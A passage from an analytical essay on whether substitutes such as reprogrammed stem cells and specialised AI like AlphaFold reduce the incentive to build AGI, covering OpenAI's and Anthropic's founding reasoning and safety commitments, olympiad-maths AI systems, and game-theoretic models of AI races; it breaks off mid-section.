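In *Democracy Derived?*, Scott, McCormick and colleagues (2011) checked whether reprogrammed cells were replacing embryonic ones. They recorded which cells researchers used in papers from 2008 to 2010. In 2008, only 15 papers used reprogrammed cells, and three of those also used embryonic ones. By 2010, 161 of 574 papers used reprogrammed cells, and 100 of the 161 used both kinds. Only 61 of that year's papers, or about 11%, used no embryonic cells.

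Scott and colleagues also questioned 118 scientists at a conference. Those who used both kinds of cell usually wanted embryonic cells as a standard of comparison, since only side-by-side tests can show whether a reprogrammed cell behaves like an embryonic one. Among senior authors who worked with reprogrammed cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 had published with both kinds and only 14 with reprogrammed cells alone. The paper concludes that the two are complementary, and that cutting off money for embryonic research would also have damaged work on reprogrammed cells.

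That is good evidence about the first three years, but scientists most need to compare a new method with the old one before they trust it. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they might be watching a period of vetting before one technology eclipsed the other. In the United States, federal money was also available only for approved lines of embryonic cells, and in 2010 a court briefly blocked new funding. Some scientists may have taken up reprogrammed cells to escape these restrictions, in which case the counts overstate how attractive the cells were on their merits.

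Clinical trials of embryonic cells increased sharply from 2012, years after reprogrammed cells had appeared as a substitute, according to *Advancements in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. This is probably because treatments take a long time to get from the laboratory to patients. Ilic and Ogilvie (2022), in *Pluripotent Stem Cells in Clinical Setting*, counted 90 trials of both kinds by the end of 2021. More of the trials still used embryonic cells, but those using reprogrammed cells had enrolled nearly twice as many people.

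Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, observed a switch towards reprogrammed cells from 2018 onwards. Most developers were making treatments from donors' cells rather than the patient's own, although a perfect match with the patient had been one of the main attractions of reprogrammed cells. The 2024 registry search also suggests a switch towards reprogrammed cells, but its totals are only keyword hits. A similar search in *A comprehensive analysis of induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC) production and applications* returned 89 results for reprogrammed cells, of which only 20 were trials of treatments made from them.

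Reprogrammed cells have since become an argument for restricting research on embryonic ones. In January 2026 the main American funder of medical research, NIH (2026), stopped accepting new lines of embryonic cells and asked for advice on how to rely on them less. AABB's *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies* (2026) reports that the 503 lines already approved remained eligible for funding, and that the agency cited the growing use of reprogrammed and adult cells. The ISSCR, an international society of stem cell researchers, replied that embryonic cells were still a "gold standard". The anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, in its *Public Comment* (2026), urged the agency to stop funding research on embryonic cells. Reprogrammed cells did not settle the moral dispute, but they made restrictions easier to support.

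### Why the outcomes differed, and where AGI fits

Binding rules only partly explain why CFCs nearly disappeared and embryonic stem cells did not. Refrigerator owners want cold food and have no use for CFCs once another chemical can keep it cold. But a biologist may want the embryonic cell itself, as a reference or to study how embryos develop.

Competition also affected the two switches differently. A company that sold expensive refrigerants could lose customers to rivals that still sold CFCs, so it needed a rule that bound them too. A laboratory that used only reprogrammed cells lost little if another used embryonic ones, and it could learn from the other's results. In the terms of the worked example, reprogrammed cells kept most of their value when a rival had embryonic ones, so scientists could switch gradually and without any agreement.

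With both CFCs and embryonic stem cells, people could check whether a substitute did what the original did. Biologists injected reprogrammed mouse cells into mouse embryos to see whether the cells developed into all the basic layers of tissue. Nobody can compare AI tools with AGI in this way before AGI exists, and the companies trying to build it expect it to do things that no tool will, such as replacing whole workforces.

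DuPont agreed to give up a product whose real price had been flat for a decade, in return for the chance to sell a more profitable one. AGI developers would have to give up something they expect to be worth far more than anything they now sell. Like the Montreal Protocol, legal limits on AGI could cut non-members off from trade, for instance in advanced chips, but their effect would also depend on how much countries expect to gain from AGI. In the example with 101 countries, a country that stays out can lose at most 100. If its government believes it would lose 150 by giving up AGI, it will stay out even when every other country has joined.

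## OpenAI's founding and the rivals that followed

People who feared AGI founded several of the frontier developers because they did not want someone else to control it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AGI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

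The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. The collection is not a neutral sample, because both sides had a case to make, but it shows how the founders argued in private. Within a month, Altman had defined the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, and Musk agreed.

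### Keeping up with Google

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, announcing $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had insisted on a figure much bigger than $100 million to avoid sounding "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

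Computing power soon became the larger expense. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, reported that a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before to stay competitive. A month later he wrote that OpenAI should secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and guessed that AGI would require less than $10 billion of hardware. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI had presented its freedom from financial obligations as a reason to trust it when it launched, but gave up part of that freedom because it could not keep up otherwise.

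### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would typically do so if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Musk, who had left the board in February, saw a draft and replied "Sounds fine".

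The clause would have removed one competitor at the stage when haste is most dangerous. But OpenAI was only promising to let someone else build AGI, and it would decide who qualified. DeepMind was the most obvious candidate in 2018. Yet in September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, had told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They seem very unlikely to have given him their staff and computers. Rivals also had no way to check that OpenAI would keep its word, so the clause gave them little reason to slow down.

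OpenAI later cited the clause as one of the ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The clause does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not explicitly withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He now expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could cover more situations than the clause, but it does not specify what would trigger such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

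### Anthropic's reasons and its pause commitment

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) also says it hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards.

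The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was stricter about pausing. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This applied whatever its competitors did. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors:

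| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protections, delaying as needed |
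| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The first promise is relatively easy to keep, because a developer with a long lead can wait without being overtaken. The second depends on assurance about every other developer. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted this policy and none had a significant lead, one company with weak protections would release all the others from any promise to delay.

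In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises don't cover. That may well matter in practice, but a competitor can't rely on an option to pause as it could on a commitment.

Anthropic had reasons for the change besides competition. It found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of its planned protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also said that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead. Still, one executive, quoted by Semafor, explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi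 Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

### Musk's pause letter, xAI and the lawsuit

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That July he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Musk had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, according to Fortune (2023), but by November he was selling a rival to OpenAI's chatbot.

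Musk could have signed the letter because he wanted everybody to pause, and still founded the company because nobody did. But a pause would also have helped a newcomer catch up with the leaders, so his signature is weak evidence that he would have held back if others had.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that its founders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed by 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm.

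Emails from the case show that the founders were divided in September 2017 over control of a proposed for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They had joined him partly to prevent Hassabis from becoming a dictator, and now they feared Musk could become one. They also told Altman they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

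### When "it will be built anyway" is a good reason

All three companies have relied on some version of the argument that AGI is coming anyway, so it is better if they build it. Whether this justifies starting another company depends on how likely the new company is to build AGI first, how much safer its AGI would be, and how much its entry increases the danger for everyone.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if the existing leader builds AGI and 20% if a newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 30% to about 27%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, adding five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is about 32%, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Entering helps only if the newcomer's chance of winning, multiplied by its safety advantage, exceeds the risk it adds. If the newcomer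 were one of five equally matched companies, with the same ten-point advantage over the other four, it would reduce the risk by only two points before counting the effect of hurrying.

Altman had good grounds in 2015 for thinking that AGI research would continue without him. DeepMind was already working on it, and Google could easily afford to fund it. But the research might have gone more slowly without OpenAI, which probably helped DeepMind. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms directly in its work on simulated movement. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that publishing research might be helping Google "for free".

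New companies also make the belief that AGI is coming anyway more accurate. In 2015 Altman was mainly worried about Google. By 2023 Musk could point to both Google and OpenAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had pushed Google DeepMind to hurry. Each founder could truthfully say that AGI was coming with or without their company, even though together they had made it much harder to stop. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest, although each might still be safer than Google.

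### What the founders gained

The belief was useful to OpenAI before it had anything to sell. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and Sutskever had earlier defended sharing research partly because it helped with recruitment. Large companies were also interested in investing. During the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing Musk about control.

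Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the time of the 2026 verdict. OpenAI's nonprofit held a stake worth about $130 billion after the 2025 restructuring, according to SFist, so some of the gain went to the organisation that was supposed to protect the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity. Musk's reward is a share in xAI, now part of SpaceX, which was preparing for a stock market listing that Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* describes as potentially record-breaking. Anthropic sells Claude to companies such as KPMG, which has a workforce of more than 276,000.

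The founders may well have been sincere, since they worried about AGI dictatorships in emails they had little reason to expect anyone else to read. But they had much more to gain from concluding that they should build AGI than that they should try to stop it, so there is good reason to check their reasoning carefully.

### Did safety-minded developers change the industry?

The founders' best reply is that their influence depended on taking part in AI development. OpenAI's Charter calls policy and safety advocacy "insufficient" without work at the cutting edge. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies added filters like its own, meant to block help with biological weapons. It also says that the principles behind such policies informed laws in California and New York, as well as the European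 Union's code of practice.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the timing alone cannot show how much its competitors would have done without it. Still, the influence is plausible, because a company that has to ship a product can show that a safeguard is commercially practical, which an outside critic cannot easily do. Anthropic also acknowledges what failed, including its hope that reaching danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act.

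The practices that spread were mostly about how to build powerful models safely. Competition seems to have influenced Anthropic's decisions about whether to slow down more than Anthropic influenced those of its competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators.

### Why a substitute would not have been enough

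No one in *OpenAI Email Archives* asks whether something short of AGI would be enough, though some passages are redacted. OpenAI's launch statement described AI as "an extension of individual human wills", which sounds like tool AI, but the founders expected to achieve this by building general AI. In 2016 a journalist sent Musk comments by Mark Zuckerberg, who had praised a system that could diagnose skin lesions and dismissed fears of AI as hysterical. Musk replied that no one company or person should control AI's power, but did not discuss whether such specialised systems might make AGI less necessary.

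In 2018, Karpathy proposed a specialised system as a way to fund AI research on Google's scale. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and help it develop self-driving cars, whose sales could then pay for the research. Musk agreed that this was the only path with any hope of competing with Google.

The founders feared that Google would control AGI, so it made sense for them to ignore substitutes. A superb medical or driving system would not have prevented that, and Musk thought that without drastic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Only a substitute that protected them from whoever built AGI first, or good evidence that Google was not trying to build it, could have weakened their incentive.

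Anthropic's 2026 policy sets out when the company would delay a dangerous model, but it does not cover the option of stopping at a less general or less autonomous kind of AI either. In his principles from the same year, Altman promises to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. Earlier that month, Euronews reports, he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. He proposed to achieve this by sharing the technology widely, which still requires somebody to build it.

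## AlphaFold and olympiad mathematics: what followed specialised successes

OpenAI's founders showed little interest in whether specialised systems might make AGI unnecessary. DeepMind, the laboratory they feared, later built the best-known specialised system, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and John Jumper, who led the project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. If success with a substitute makes people less eager to build AGI, DeepMind is a good place to look for the effect.

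### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but to find the shape, researchers used to have to study each protein with X-rays. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, a video interview from April 2026, Abram says that finding a single structure took years of work and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

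AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, first looks up similar proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would spoil the fit. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and refines it many times, for example by checking that the distances between any three positions are compatible. It then turns the table into coordinates for the atoms, feeds the result back in to improve it, and estimates how reliable each part is. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

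In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition held every two years to test predictions of protein structure. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures have been found by experiment but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result. Its typical error for the protein's backbone was less than the width of a carbon atom, and about a third of the next best team's.

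DeepMind first planned a website where biologists would submit a protein and wait for its predicted structure. Hassabis told Abram that during a meeting in 2021 he worked out on his phone that this was unnecessary. Scientists knew of about 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold could predict the structure of one in roughly ten seconds, so 63 machines could get through them all in about a year. DeepMind put the results in a free database, which more than three million scientists now use, by Hassabis's count.

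Some researchers combined AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a very large protein assembly that lets material in and out of the cell's nucleus. Hassabis also mentions people who study wheat, or diseases such as malaria and Chagas disease that attract little commercial research, and who could rarely afford to determine structures themselves. For the single step of finding a protein's structure, a specialised system did nearly everything its users could have asked of AGI.

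### From shapes to drugs

Developing a drug requires much more than knowing the shape of its target. Hassabis says that the process takes about ten years on average, and that only about 10% of candidates get through all the clinical stages. In 2021 DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs to work on other parts of the problem with additional specialised models.

In the process Hassabis describes, one model proposes a compound and another predicts how strongly it will attach to the protein that matters in the disease. The software then checks whether the compound would also attach to any of the other 20,000 or so proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. It modifies the compound and repeats these steps, and chemists test only the final candidates in the laboratory.

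By April 2026 Isomorphic had 18 or 19 drug programmes, in areas including cancer, heart disease and immunology. Fortune reports that it raised $2.1 billion in 2026 to pay for computing power, data and more programmes. Its products are still unproven in patients. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that the programmes were preclinical and that the company hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year. Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026) says that American regulators had already cleared a first compound in January, which is hard to reconcile with Lichtenberg's account and needs confirmation.

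Even so, medicine does not necessarily have to wait for AGI. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes six. A machine that found the drug instantly would still leave six years of testing. AGI could also choose candidates that fail less often, but so could better specialised models. In medicine, AGI's advantage over good specialised tools may therefore be smaller than the difference in intelligence suggests, at least while regulators require trials.

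### "More things like AlphaFold"

Hassabis has said that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* attributes the remark to the April 2026 interview, but there Abram was reading back to Hassabis what he had told The Guardian in 2025. Crouse's *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025) reported the Guardian interview on 5 August 2025. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes a similar remark from DeepMind's podcast.

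In his longer answer to Abram, he described pursuing both AGI and specialised systems, although the remark on its own sounds like regret that the industry chose AGI over them. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, in an organisation like the particle physics laboratory CERN, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. That might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, researchers would have used the same general algorithms to build many narrow systems, and the public would have had new medicines, materials and energy sources without waiting for AGI.

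So Hassabis wanted specialised systems to make a slower route to AGI acceptable. This is a more modest and more plausible version of the claim that alternatives weaken the incentive to build AGI. If AGI would bring benefits worth 100 a year and specialised systems bring 40, each year of delay means losing 60 instead of 100. A society with good specialised tools therefore loses less by being cautious, even if it never gives up on AGI.

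AlphaFold may also have been part of DeepMind's pursuit of AGI from the start. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis sums up the original plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He told Scientific American, in *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, that AlphaFold began roughly the day after the team came home from Seoul, where AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He took that match as a sign that DeepMind's learning methods were ready for science.

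Hassabis had also been dissatisfied with narrow machines since the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play noughts and crosses, and he thought something so limited was not "proper AI". AlphaFold has the same limitation. It drew on research into general learning methods, but a program that predicts protein shapes is not obviously much closer to AGI than one that plays chess.

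AlphaFold's influence on what people expected from AI may have mattered more. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis cites AlphaFold as a sign that AI can model many of nature's complex systems. To someone who already wants AGI, a specialised success is evidence of how much a general system might achieve, so it can strengthen the incentive to build AGI rather than weaken it.

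DeepMind's research before ChatGPT supports this reading. In December 2021, when AlphaFold was the most admired AI system in science, DeepMind published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it one of the largest at the time. AlphaFold's success had not stopped DeepMind from working on general models, though it was in less of a hurry to sell them.

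### Google's response to ChatGPT

In an interview a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material (recalled in Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

Google was holding back at the time, partly out of caution and partly because it underestimated public demand. Hassabis says the leading laboratories had systems fairly equivalent to ChatGPT, but their developers were so aware of the flaws, such as a tendency to make things up, that they did not expect the public to find much use for the systems. OpenAI seems not to have expected much demand either. Google stopped holding back when ChatGPT's popularity showed that the demand existed.

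ChatGPT caught Google off guard, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the resulting Google DeepMind. He became responsible for consumer products he had previously paid little attention to, including the Gemini models that compete with OpenAI's.

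AlphaFold could not protect Google's search business from ChatGPT. In 2022 search advertising brought in more than half of the roughly $283 billion in revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a chatbot that answers questions directly might take some of that business. Google had given AlphaFold's protein structures away, so it had no large AlphaFold profit to lose, and the structures gave most people little reason to keep using its search engine.

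In the worked example, a single number, the value when behind, covered both a system's value to its users and its value to its developer as a defence against competitors. These differed for AlphaFold. It was as useful to biologists the day after ChatGPT's release as the day before, but it gave Google, which decided what to build next, almost no defence against a competitor with a better general model.

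Hassabis told Abram that the change has had some benefits. Competition has produced faster progress, lets people get used to AI gradually, and exposes models to millions of users who find faults that no internal test would. But he also described a "ferocious" commercial race alongside rivalry between the United States and China. In June 2026 he worried publicly about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

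### What happened to the AlphaFold team

In the year to July 2026, Google DeepMind moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, says nearly a quarter of the full-time employees among them have left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said its strategy for nine years had been to give each project one concrete goal, and that this had since "evolved". DeepMind now also builds systems around Gemini that help scientists with many kinds of problem and may eventually automate parts of their research.

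In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph gives a more innocent explanation: AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. Some of the team also moved to other specialised projects, such as enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic. These moves fit badly with the idea that Google lost interest in specialised science.

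Jumper's own path is harder to explain in this way. Earlier in 2026 Google moved him, a Nobel laureate for his work on protein structures, and a colleague to a group working on its AI's programming ability, where it most needed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. When a specialised project is finished, its staff become available to AGI developers, who can always use another good researcher.

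In August Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and prominent departures. Hassabis said that AGI was close and he wanted time to influence how it arrives. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quotes him as saying he had worked towards AGI his "whole life". He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic, which lets him return to specialised systems, but Gemini continues under Koray Kavukcuoglu.

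### The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026

General models have so far given AlphaFold no serious competition, but they have competed heavily with specialised systems for mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, allows an unusually clear comparison between the two kinds of system. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total, and each solution must be a complete proof. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

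In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried the olympiad problems with two specialised systems. One of them, AlphaProof, worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This let it learn much as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had done. AlphaZero began by playing 100,000 games against itself with random moves, then trained a slightly better version on the results. After about 17 such rounds it could beat the best players. AlphaProof searched for proofs of a very large collection of formal problems and trained on each proof that Lean accepted. During the contest it did the same with variations of the problem it was stuck on.

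AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one geometry problem in 19 seconds. A language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a separate program used strict rules to work out what followed from them. AlphaProof solved three other problems, including the hardest, which only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. Neither system could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

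A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI entered general language models, which read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Specialised | General | General |
| Proofs | Formal | Natural language | Natural language |
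| Time | From seconds to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Score out of 42 | 28, one short of gold | 35, gold | 35, gold |
| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | The olympiad's official coordinators | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

Google's 2025 result is the better verified, because the people who graded the students also graded Gemini. Calling the model "general" needs a little qualification, since Google had trained this version of Gemini further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. Publicly available models did far worse at the time. When the independent project MathArena tested them on the same problems, the best scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

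Specialised systems had improved too. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, which also writes formal proofs, earned 30 points in three days. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, solved five of the six problems with proofs checked in Lean. The general models scored as well or better, but their clearer advantage was that they kept to the students' time limit and needed nobody to translate the problems into formal language.

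In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, made up of ten questions from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that uses Gemini to write proofs, check them for mistakes and revise them. It produced solutions to six of the ten questions, and most of the experts the company consulted judged those six correct. OpenAI thought that at least five answers from one of its internal models were probably right, though its staff had given the model some guidance. Both results are the companies' own assessments, and ten questions are too few to rank the two systems. In the second half of 2026, Mint listed proving abstract conjectures alongside rewriting emails as something AI already does.

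### Why mathematics went one way and proteins another

Mathematical proofs are text, and language models had already been trained on an enormous number of them. Much of the skill in proving things, such as noticing that an approach fails and trying another, is also useful for programming and other reasoning, so companies were already paying to develop it. Developers of specialised provers had to recover their costs from mathematics alone. These provers also depended on translation into formal language, which is especially awkward for the kind of combinatorics problem that AlphaProof failed to solve.

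Predicting a protein's structure means producing coordinates for thousands of atoms. Few people, however intelligent, could work these out by reasoning about the amino-acid sequence, and there is little text to learn it from. Prediction relies on a large collection of measured structures and a program designed around the geometry of molecules, so better judgement gives a general model little advantage.

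Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records and can forecast global weather for the next ten days in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European weather centre, on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. Its input and output are millions of numbers on a grid, which a chatbot producing one word at a time would be far too slow to generate, even if it could make the forecast.

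Specialised models therefore seem least likely to be overtaken by general ones where the data are measurements and the answer is a large array of numbers, and most likely where an expert could write out the answer. This pattern comes from only three fields, and a future general model might train on molecular and weather data as well as text. But it suggests that a programme of domain-specific systems like Microsoft's has better prospects in drug chemistry than in law or software.

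General systems can use specialised ones, so a specialised system isn't a rival to them even if it stays better in its field. In the Virtual Lab, described in 2025 by a team led from Stanford University, agents based on an OpenAI language model acted as a research group to design small antibody-like proteins that would attach to new variants of the Covid virus. The agents decided to combine a version of AlphaFold with two other specialised programs, wrote the code to connect them and produced 92 designs. Laboratory tests found two that looked promising against recent variants. A human researcher set the goal and commented on the work, but the agents supplied most of the ideas. Google DeepMind's new Gemini-based systems for scientists also suggest that general systems can use specialised ones.

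People can use AlphaFold in the same way, and many do. Nobody has to choose between AlphaFold and AGI, because AlphaFold is free to download and whoever builds AGI can still use specialised tools. Someone who did have to choose between AlphaFold and an AGI without it might reasonably prefer AlphaFold for some purposes.

This changes the result of the worked example. With a substitute worth 60, mutual restraint was stable because a player who built AGI alone would get 50. If the same tools also add 20 to the value of AGI, building alone yields 70 and restraint is no longer stable. Better tools would make it stable again only if they added more value for people working without AGI than they added to AGI. That may be true in medicine for some time, since clinical trials would slow progress with or without AGI. It is less likely in fields such as software, where an agent can run a tool thousands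 of times before a person has read the first result.

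## Models and experiments of AI races

In the worked example, each player chose once between building AGI and holding back. Real developers also decide how fast to go and how careful to be, and they can change course when a rival does. Researchers have built formal models of AI races that include some of these choices, and two of these researchers have run an experiment in which pairs of people competed in a simple race. Most of this work is about how dangerous a race becomes, not whether a substitute could prevent it. But several of the models include a number that is equivalent to the value when behind, so we can use them to see how much that value matters.

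### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 lowers its score by 0.7 and still runs a 30% risk of disaster if it wins.

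A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas use only the payoff, so a team that expects a rival's AI to ruin its business has high enmity even if it likes the rival. A substitute that raised the losers' payoff, the value when behind, would have the same effect as friendlier relations.

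This is easiest to see when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − 0.3, and its expected payoff would then equal that safety level. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. It will accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*. When defeat is less bad for the second team, the leader is more careful, because it can choose a higher *s* and still win. With enmity at 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and with enmity at 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe.

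If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is the highest possible capability. The paper has similar formulas for teams with more information. With *μ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

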